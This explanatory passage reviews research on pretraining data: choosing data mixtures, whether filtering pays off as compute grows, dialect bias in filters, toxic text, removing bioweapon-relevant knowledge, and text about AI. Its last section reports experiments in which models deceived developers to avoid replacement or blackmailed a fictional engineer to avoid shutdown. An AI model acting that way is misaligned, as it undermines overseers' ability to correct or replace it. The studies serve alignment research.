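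The researchers compared the methods on models with 4 billion parameters trained on 80 billion tokens. The training corpus combined Wettig's 24 topics with mathematics and code. Each column gives the accuracy of models trained on mixtures tuned for that test. MBPP contains short programming tasks.

| Method | HellaSwag | MBPP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus's own shares | 63.2 | 30.4 | 21.4 |
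| RegMix | 65.9 | 30.4 | 13.5 |
| Olmix | 66.7 | 30.2 | 29.4 |
| LinMix | 69.6 | 44.4 | 33.7 |

A model trained on the mixture that RegMix chose for GSM8K, a school mathematics test, scored 13.5, while one trained on the unadjusted corpus scored 21.4. Each score comes from one training run, and the comparison comes from the LinMix team, but the drop is large. A proxy search can therefore make a model worse, and a developer would only find out by also training a larger model on the unadjusted corpus.

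LinMix also needs human oversight. With 24 topics and HellaSwag as the target, filling the most helpful domains first would train the model on only four of them: health, home and hobbies, food and dining, and adult pages. Changing the formula so that each extra token from a domain counts for less brought in four more topics and raised the score.

The largest models in these tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on far less text than the trillions of tokens used for Olmo 3 or Beam. Wettig and colleagues say it is uncertain how well their mixtures would transfer to other model sizes.

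## Whether filtering still helps as computing power grows

Most tests of filters train small models on a small part of the available text. These runs would leave out most pages even without a filter, so the filter only changes which pages they use. In a run large enough to use every page, a strict filter also makes the model train on the same text more than once.

### What better data is worth on a small budget

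In September 2026, Patel and Han published an experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that measured how much progress in pretraining came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public corpus and one model recipe, meaning the model's design and its training procedure and settings. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the corpora from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit, to the much larger UltraFineWeb.

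They trained models on five budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 operations (single additions or multiplications), using the standard estimate:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each compute budget, they tried several model sizes and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same corpus. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, which at 10^19 operations gives a model with about 290 million parameters and 5.8 billion training tokens.

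A fixed loss test would favour whichever corpus most resembled it, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks. They defined the gain from a new corpus or recipe as

gain = operations needed with the old one ÷ operations needed with the new one, for the same score

At 10^19 operations, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 12.0-fold for data (1.51-fold per year) and 3.7-fold for recipes (1.24-fold per year). Changing both together gave a gain of about 15-fold (1.57-fold per year). The two gains seem to overlap, since multiplying them would give 44-fold.

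The 12.0 figure reflects wider crawling and better extraction as well as filtering, and it depends on the benchmark. The Pile did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, code and court opinions help little with questions in everyday English. Patel and Han also point out that many recipe changes exist to keep very large runs stable, so their benefit would not show up in a small run. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most progress in software may come from better data, and much of the rest from a few changes that help at scale.

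The largest known training run used about 50 million times as many operations as the biggest budget in this experiment. At 5.8 billion tokens, even OpenWebText had enough text for every budget. Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well.

### Training on an unfiltered sample

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied the opposite case, in which text is scarce but computing power is plentiful. The title refers to a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton on how hand-designed methods tend to lose to simpler ones that make better use of computing power.

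They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's unfiltered pool of 240 trillion and made five filtered versions of it.

| Version | What the filter requires or does | Share kept | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | | 100% | 670 million |
| Stopwords | at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | limited repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million |
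| English | a high enough score from a language detector | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | these three rules and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM | RefinedWeb's rules, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models of several sizes on each version, for anything from a single pass to well over a hundred. For each version they looked for the lowest loss that any model reached, whatever it cost:

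best loss = minimum, over model sizes and training lengths, of the loss on held-out text

The held-out text came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written educational text. All three are clean, so being good at predicting junk did not improve a model's score on this test.

Models with 15 million parameters never reached as low a loss when trained on the unfiltered sample as when trained on text from the four looser filters, even after 100 billion training tokens, or about 150 passes. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than with any of the five filters. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion parameters trained on unfiltered text. That is a perplexity of about 29, so even this model was weak.

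The DCLM version had only 14 million tokens, which is very few for a model of this size. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM text, more than the RefinedWeb version had. Unfiltered text still gave a lower loss when the model was large enough and trained long enough.

### Shuffled words and random strings

The researchers then added junk to the unfiltered sample. For one test, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and strung them together into documents. For the other, they took Common Crawl pages that were not in the sample and shuffled the words of each one. The shuffled text was up to eight times the size of the original sample.

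Both kinds of junk, random strings and shuffled pages, harmed the smallest model. In larger models, the gap between those trained on clean text and those trained with random strings narrowed but did not always close. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages ended up better than those trained without them, except for the one given the most shuffled pages, which was still improving when training stopped.

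Shuffled pages can help because they still show which words occur together. In a shuffled copy of the gardening club's page, "blight", "tomato" and "copper" would still appear near each other. Random strings contain no such information, but a model can recognise them after a few letters and treat them separately. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, in which junk biographies reduced the number of facts a model stored, because their models had limited capacity and saw each fact a limited number of times.

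A model needs some context to recognise junk. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where there is too little context to detect shuffling. Mohri and colleagues consider this a minor drawback, because people rarely need only a few tokens.

### From 670 million tokens to 240 trillion

The larger the unfiltered pool, the more training a model needs before it does better on that pool than on the filtered version. The table gives the approximate point at which this happened for a model with 1 billion parameters and RefinedWeb's filters.

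| Size of unfiltered pool | Passes needed | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | 1 | 0.7 billion |
| 2 billion | 3 | 6 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 100 billion |

When the pool grew 15-fold, the training needed to reach the crossover grew about 150-fold. Larger models reached it in fewer passes, while a model with 80 million parameters never reached it on the largest pool.

To estimate the crossover for the whole 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues extended these trends in two ways. One assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, and the other assumes four passes through the text. Both give about 10^30 operations. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the formula for operations implies very different runs:

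| Assumption | Parameters | Training tokens | Passes through the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens per parameter | 17 trillion | 10,000 trillion | 42 |
| Four passes | 174 trillion | 960 trillion | 4 |

In both cases the estimate extends from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI. The projected crossover is 2,000 times as large. Epoch estimates that the largest runs grow about fivefold a year, and at that rate they would reach the crossover in a little under five years. Mohri's team cites a forecast of 10^29 operations by 2030, which is a tenth of the crossover. Undisclosed runs may be larger than Grok 4's, but probably not thousands of times larger.

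Mohri and colleagues do not claim that developers should stop filtering now. They expect filtering to stay important wherever computing is the limit.

### Repeated passes and duplicate pages

Whether filtered text does better than unfiltered text depends on how much harm repetition does. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus could do better than one pass over a corpus ten times as large.

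Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, came closest to directly testing Mohri's argument. They compared one pass over DCLM's unfiltered pool with 32 passes over its filtered version, and the single pass gave the lower loss. They also trained on mixtures of the two, and for the same number of passes, mixtures with a larger share of filtered text always gave better results. They conclude that a moderately strict filter would probably do better than either extreme.

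Their main subject was mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and have become the usual design for large models. An ordinary model with 80 million parameters tolerated about eight passes over the data. Mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to get worse at four passes, and at 32 they did worse than the ordinary models. The harm depended on the total number of parameters, including inactive ones. *A Bitter Lesson* tested only ordinary models. A strict filter would probably harm a mixture-of-experts model sooner, but so would the 42 passes in the projection above.

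Other work also indicates that small trials are a poor guide to how many times to repeat training text. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, found that the best number of passes through the data changes with model size. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that larger models overfit more to repeated text.

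Mohri's sample contains about one in every 360,000 tokens in the pool, so a page with a thousand copies in the pool would usually be missing from the sample and would almost never appear in it twice. Random sampling had therefore already removed most duplicates. The results support keeping low-scoring pages, but they give little evidence on whether to keep every copy of a page.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated text in a corpus reduced what models gained from a given amount of computing, though the largest model had only 344 million parameters. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that their sample has fewer duplicates than the full crawl but do not expect this to change their conclusions. If their trend holds, removing duplicates first would bring the crossover closer by shrinking the pool.

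### Loss, benchmarks and false statements

Mohri's team relied on loss because benchmarks gave noisy results for such small models, though they found roughly the same trends on three easy benchmarks (PIQA, ARC-Easy and Social IQA). But Nait Saada and colleagues found that loss and benchmark results can diverge under strict filtering, so comparing models by loss may understate how much filters help with question answering.

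Developers disagree about how far to rely on loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using it as a common measure to compare developers' models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss helps forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and acting as assistants. Nobody has yet tested whether the advantage of unfiltered text remains after that stage.

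False statements are a harder case than junk, because a model cannot set them aside by their form. Mohri and colleagues expect a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn it. They analyse this with a simple theory in which a model's belief in an answer equals the share of similar training passages that give it. The improvement in loss from a filter is then

gain = −ln(P + (1 − P) × r)

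where P is the share of relevant passages that are correct, and r is the share of wrong passages that the filter keeps divided by the share of correct ones. If r is 1, the filter removes both equally and the gain is zero. If r is above 1, the filter does harm.

To estimate P, they searched Common Crawl for pages that mentioned keywords from questions in four MMLU subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least 12 to 1. With P at about 0.92, a perfect filter would gain only −ln 0.92, or 0.08. But most pages neither supported nor contradicted the answer, and the subjects had unusual keywords, so the estimate may not hold for subjects with more misinformation. The pool also predates 2023, and the share of AI-written pages has grown a lot since.

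### Looser thresholds for larger budgets

As computing power grows, a looser filter may become better than a strict one well before a developer should stop filtering altogether. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering made a model worse on many tasks, and suggested that strict filtering optimizes for the filter's score at the expense of real quality. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that for models trained on captioned images, keeping only the best tenth of the data helped in short training runs but hurt in long ones, when the model had seen each example about 32 times.

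The most detailed evidence for text is from Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. They ranked documents in Nemotron-CC by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of them. No model repeated its text, so any preference for a looser filter had to come from something other than repetition. The best share rose with computing:

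best share to keep, in percent = 4 × 10^−5 × operations^0.25

| Operations | Best share by the formula |
|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% |
| 10^23 | 22% |
| 4 × 10^25 | 100% |

The last row extrapolates far beyond their models, which used at most 10^22 operations, and they warn that the formula may fail as the share approaches 100%. The row doesn't conflict with Mohri's 10^30 because Nemotron-CC is already cleaned, and a developer could reasonably use all of a cleaned corpus long before using all of the raw crawl.

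The formula assumes developers enlarge the model and the training text together. When Mizrahi and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, the best share rose much more slowly. That matters because many developers now train smaller models for longer to cut running costs. Nait Saada and colleagues ran similar tests with their own classifiers and found no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They suspect the difference comes from Mizrahi's reliance on extrapolation.

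### How much usable text there is

Developers may have to loosen their filters anyway because the supply of text is limited. Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole internet contains 200 to 500 trillion tokens. The table shows how many passes a training run would make over each of three versions of Common Crawl if it used no other text. The last two rows are for hypothetical models with 1 trillion parameters.

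| Training run | Training tokens | DCLM (3.8 trillion) | DCLM's version of RefinedWeb (24 trillion) | Unfiltered pool (240 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 5.9 trillion | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 6.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 20 trillion | 5.3 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 600 tokens per parameter | 600 trillion | 158 | 25 | 2.5 |

Real training runs also use code, papers and other sources, which lowers these numbers. Duplicates raise them, since only about 1 trillion of DCLM's tokens are unique. Mizrahi's strictest useful thresholds leave even fewer tokens, since the top tenth of Nemotron-CC has 630 billion.

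The run in the last row would take 3.6 × 10^27 operations, about seven times as many as training Grok 4 took and less than 1/200 of the projected crossover. A developer planning such a run would be severely short of strictly filtered text long before the raw crawl became the best choice.

Rewriting pages, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-CC, is one way to get more training text from a filtered corpus. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can keep replacing new pages, which they consider a crucial open question. If it can, and if unfiltered pages help because of the information in them, Mohri and colleagues expect the crossover to come at a larger amount of compute. If low-quality text instead helps mainly by preventing overfitting, they think synthetic text might be better.

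## What filtering changes in a model's knowledge and behaviour

A filter can remove most of one group's writing, or most of the text on one subject, without changing a model's average benchmark score. Developers may never notice the loss unless they test for it. They also remove some text on purpose, hoping to make a model less abusive or less useful to someone building a weapon. In both cases they usually select the text with word lists or small classifiers, because the pages have no labels.

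### Whose writing a filter removes

C4 dropped every page that contained a banned word, using a list first made to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list includes "sex" as well as several slurs. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version built without this rule and found that the rule had disproportionately removed pages that mention minority identities and pages probably written in non-white dialects of English.

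A little arithmetic shows how this happens. If a community's writing contains a listed word once every w words on average, and the uses are scattered at random, then

chance that the rule removes a page = 1 − e^(−words on the page ÷ w)

Suppose one community has reclaimed a listed slur as a friendly form of address and uses it on average once every 2,000 words, while other people use a listed word once every 20,000. A rule that removes any page containing a listed word would remove 22% of the first community's 500-word pages and 2.5% of everyone else's. For 2,000-word pages, the figures would be 63% and 10%.

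With domain labels, a developer could remove pornography and keep a clinic's advice on contraception. The labels would be less useful for preserving dialects, since people write about every subject in every dialect. A developer would need separate dialect labels to see that a filter was removing a dialect.

Most newer corpora rely on classifiers, which have a similar problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on two equal-sized sets of web texts. A dialect model had rated each text in one set at least 80% likely to be African American English, and each text in the other at least 80% likely to be white mainstream English. Most of the filters were more likely to keep the mainstream texts. The study also tested the filters on social media posts, hip-hop lyrics and dialogues, because African American English looks different in each.

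Filters also favour some occupations and places. *AboutMe* (Lucy and colleagues, 2024) used website owners' descriptions of themselves on "about" pages to work out whose pages each filter removes. One strict filter kept 22% of the pages from cleaning services and raised their share of the text from 2.2% to 4.3%, which implies that it kept only about 11% of all pages. Language detectors also missed English pages from some parts of the world, presumably because the English there differs from the English they were trained on.

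These studies count pages, so they don't show how much worse a model becomes at understanding a dialect when text in that dialect is missing. There is even less evidence on smaller languages. Ostendorff found that DCLM's and Nvidia's quality classifiers ranked English and non-English hosts in opposite orders, which suggests that such scores are poor measures of quality outside English.

### Toxic text

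Removing abusive text makes a model less abusive but also slightly worse at recognising abuse, which matters for moderating a forum. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured both effects by training models on the Pile after removing its most toxic documents. The table gives the relative change from a model trained on the full Pile, averaged over several tests.

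| Share of the Pile kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | −1.9% | −0.5% |
| 97.4% | −9.2% | −0.9% |
| 90.8% | −18.1% | −1.0% |

On these figures, filtering looks worthwhile, with a large drop in toxic output for a loss of about one percent in recognition. Filtering C4 had both effects as well.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied how toxic training data affects a model after developers have corrected its behaviour, since few people use a model straight from pretraining. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4 and added 4chan posts, which made up 0% to 25% of the text. They then tried to make each model less toxic. One method, steering, finds the parts of the network whose activity best separates toxic from harmless text and shifts that activity in the harmless direction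 as the model writes, without changing the parameters. Another, preference training, shows the model pairs of answers and rewards it for favouring the better one.

The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which shows how much damage the correction did.

| Training text | Correction | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
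|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | none | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | none | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| C4 only | preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

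The model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained on C4 alone before steering, but less toxic after it. The benefit from steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Adding 4chan data barely helped ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, with the ToxiGen score falling only from 39.3 to 37.6.

Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. They treat each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, written as a vector v of length 1, and define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

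entanglement of concept i = the largest |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

If the entanglement of "toxic" is 0.8, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves some unrelated concept by 0.8 units. In a tiny artificial network, concepts that were rare in the training text were the most entangled, and adding examples reduced the overlap. The larger models only partly fit this explanation. Simple classifiers applied to their internal activity detected toxicity better after training with 4chan. But strong steering increased the 4chan model's loss more than the other model's, to a perplexity of about 25 compared with 18, when less entanglement should have meant less damage.

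The experiment depended on labelled text. The researchers could set the share of toxic text at exactly 10% because 4chan is a single named source. In a general crawl, abuse is scattered through comment sections and quoted in news reports, so a developer can't remove all of it or set its share at a chosen level without misjudging many pages.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Developers can train a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, but a few hundred steps of further training usually undo the effect. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, which anyone can train further. Some researchers have therefore tried removing the knowledge from the pretraining text.

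In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from DCLM. They used a language model to extract a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 biology papers on sensitive subjects. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter removed only those documents that a classifier also flagged. They then tested the models' knowledge relevant to biological weapons by proxy, using harmless questions on which guessing scores 25%.

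| Filter | Targeted questions, options shown | Targeted questions, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. With the options shown, they still did better than guessing, possibly because a model can rule out some answers without knowing the subject. The general scores rose or fell by about a point, which may be chance.

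The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much training as safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this is still a small amount of training, since anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text to train on.

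Filtering can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer, so a model connected to a search engine could recover some of what the filter removed. Adding a safeguard after pretraining helped, but no model withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied passages.

The slow relearning may also have more than one cause. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that O'Brien's unfiltered model relearned the material more slowly than a filtered one after its weights were rewritten without changing its outputs. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence that a model never learned something.

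O'Brien's word list caught 98% of the relevant documents in a test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. That share is probably lower on the open web. When the researchers required the classifier to be at least 50% confident, the word list and classifier together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. By the classifier's judgement, the word list alone removed about eight harmless documents for each relevant one. The classifier also flagged harmless documents, because the researchers set its threshold very low to avoid missing relevant ones. The milder filter, which used both steps, removed a news story about oil prices that mentioned Covid and a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. It also removed French translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had been trained only on English.

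Pages about the pandemic's effects on trade or sport would be easy to keep if they carried labels for subject and kind of writing, since a sports article is unlikely to teach anyone virology. A model trained on the filtered text might know less about these effects, but general benchmarks would not reveal this, and O'Brien and colleagues did not test for it.

Anthropic's researchers tried a narrower filter and left more of the knowledge in place. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their filter lowered the score on targeted questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, this removed

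(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

of what the model knew beyond chance, with no significant loss on general tests. Two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained.

Chen's team had no labelled examples of harmful pages, so they had language models write some. The best classifier on this artificial test was a large model following written instructions, which reached an F1 score of 0.96. But when the team added it as a second check on real pretraining text, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the targeted questions than an unfiltered one. They suspect real pages differ too much from the invented ones.

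**Removing words instead of pages.** A page label is too coarse when only part of a page is unwanted. Suppose the gardening club's page on blight includes a comment from a member who got a rash from copper spray and describes the treatment. A medical filter that labels whole pages must either keep the comment or remove the blight advice with it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) avoids this choice by labelling each token. It either leaves the unwanted tokens in place and skips them when calculating the loss, or replaces them with a placeholder.

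They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less harm to the models' grasp of biology than removing documents. To express the size of the effect, they calculated

slowdown = computing used on the filtered text ÷ computing that would give the same medical loss on unfiltered text

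For the largest model, removing documents produced a slowdown of about 30, and replacing tokens produced one of over 7,000. The model trained with tokens replaced was as poor at predicting medical papers as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing. It scored around chance on two medical exams but showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. The slowdown grew with model size. However, these models are small, and medicine is a far larger and more distinct subject than weapons research.

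In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered text and added steps between the ordinary ones that trained it to predict medical text worse. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. This method depends on correct labels even more than filtering does, because it would train the model to do badly on the subjects of any pages mislabelled as medical.

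**Whether a model must know a subject to refuse it.** Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than their unfiltered one, although critics of filtering worry that a model ignorant of a dangerous subject won't recognise questions about it. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), however, reports that refusals become more precise the more of the hazardous subject a model retains. Its method puts a special token before each hazardous sentence and then trains the model to refuse questions on that material. The results may differ because medicine is easier to separate from everything else than hazardous biology is from the ordinary biology that shares its vocabulary. Chen and colleagues object to marking methods in general because they leave the knowledge in the model, where a user might still find a way to extract it.

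Methods that remove one subject from a corpus can also remove others. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that such methods could be used to suppress information for political reasons. If a censor published a corpus filtered this way, other developers might train on it without knowing what was missing.

### Text about AI

The web contains a great deal of writing about AI, from research papers to stories in which machines turn on their makers. Some researchers suspect that a model trained on this text learns to expect AI systems to misbehave, and then misbehaves when told that it is an AI.

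In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a word list to remove pages about AI and replaced them with other pages from the corpus. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% machine-written documents in which AI systems faced a dilemma. The AI systems misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant, described scenarios to it, and had it choose between two actions, one of which was harmful but useful to the AI, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being replaced. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful action.

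| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Pages about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI misbehaving added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model that ignored the scenarios would choose the harmful action 50% of the time, because the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. The 45% and 51% are close to that, so they are weak evidence on whether bad examples make a model worse. The drop to 9% is much harder to explain by chance or confusion. The drop also lasted through post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary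 web text. The added documents lowered scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 points on average.

Removing pages had less effect than adding good examples, and the word list was imprecise. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines, and it would miss any story whose machine has a name not on the list. None of WebOrganizer's 24 topics is AI, and a label for that topic alone would still group a chatbot advert with a novel about a murderous computer. To remove only the harmful portrayals, a developer would need labels for the kind of writing and for how the AI in it behaves.

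OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) repeated part of the experiment on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. After pretraining, OpenAI trained the model on about 340 million tokens of Tice's documents, using either the good or the bad examples. It then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, with no safety training. On Tice's own questions, the good examples still gave the best behaviour and the bad ones the worst, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic tests of chat and task performance, the two versions behaved mostly alike. In some cases the version trained on bad examples behaved better, perhaps because exposure to any misconduct made it easier to learn to avoid it.

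Anthropic reached a more favourable conclusion with different documents. Its earlier models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to expectations about AI that the models learned in pretraining, most likely from science fiction, and that safety training had not covered. In a related test that gave the AI a chance to sabotage research, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

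The two companies' results conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI's good and bad examples gave clearly different results on only two chat tests. One was blackmail, where the good examples did better. Anthropic's documents also explained principles and described a character, while Tice's mostly showed an AI making the right choice in one situation. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that other kinds of document, or more of them, might work better.

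Both companies added text after pretraining, so neither tested the effect of removing pages about AI from a web corpus. The evidence for that effect is the fall from 45% to 31% in Tice's experiment, which trained each model only once. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts, which appear in few documents, and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Tice's results only partly fit this. Removing pages did change the model's choices, but a small number of good examples changed them far more.
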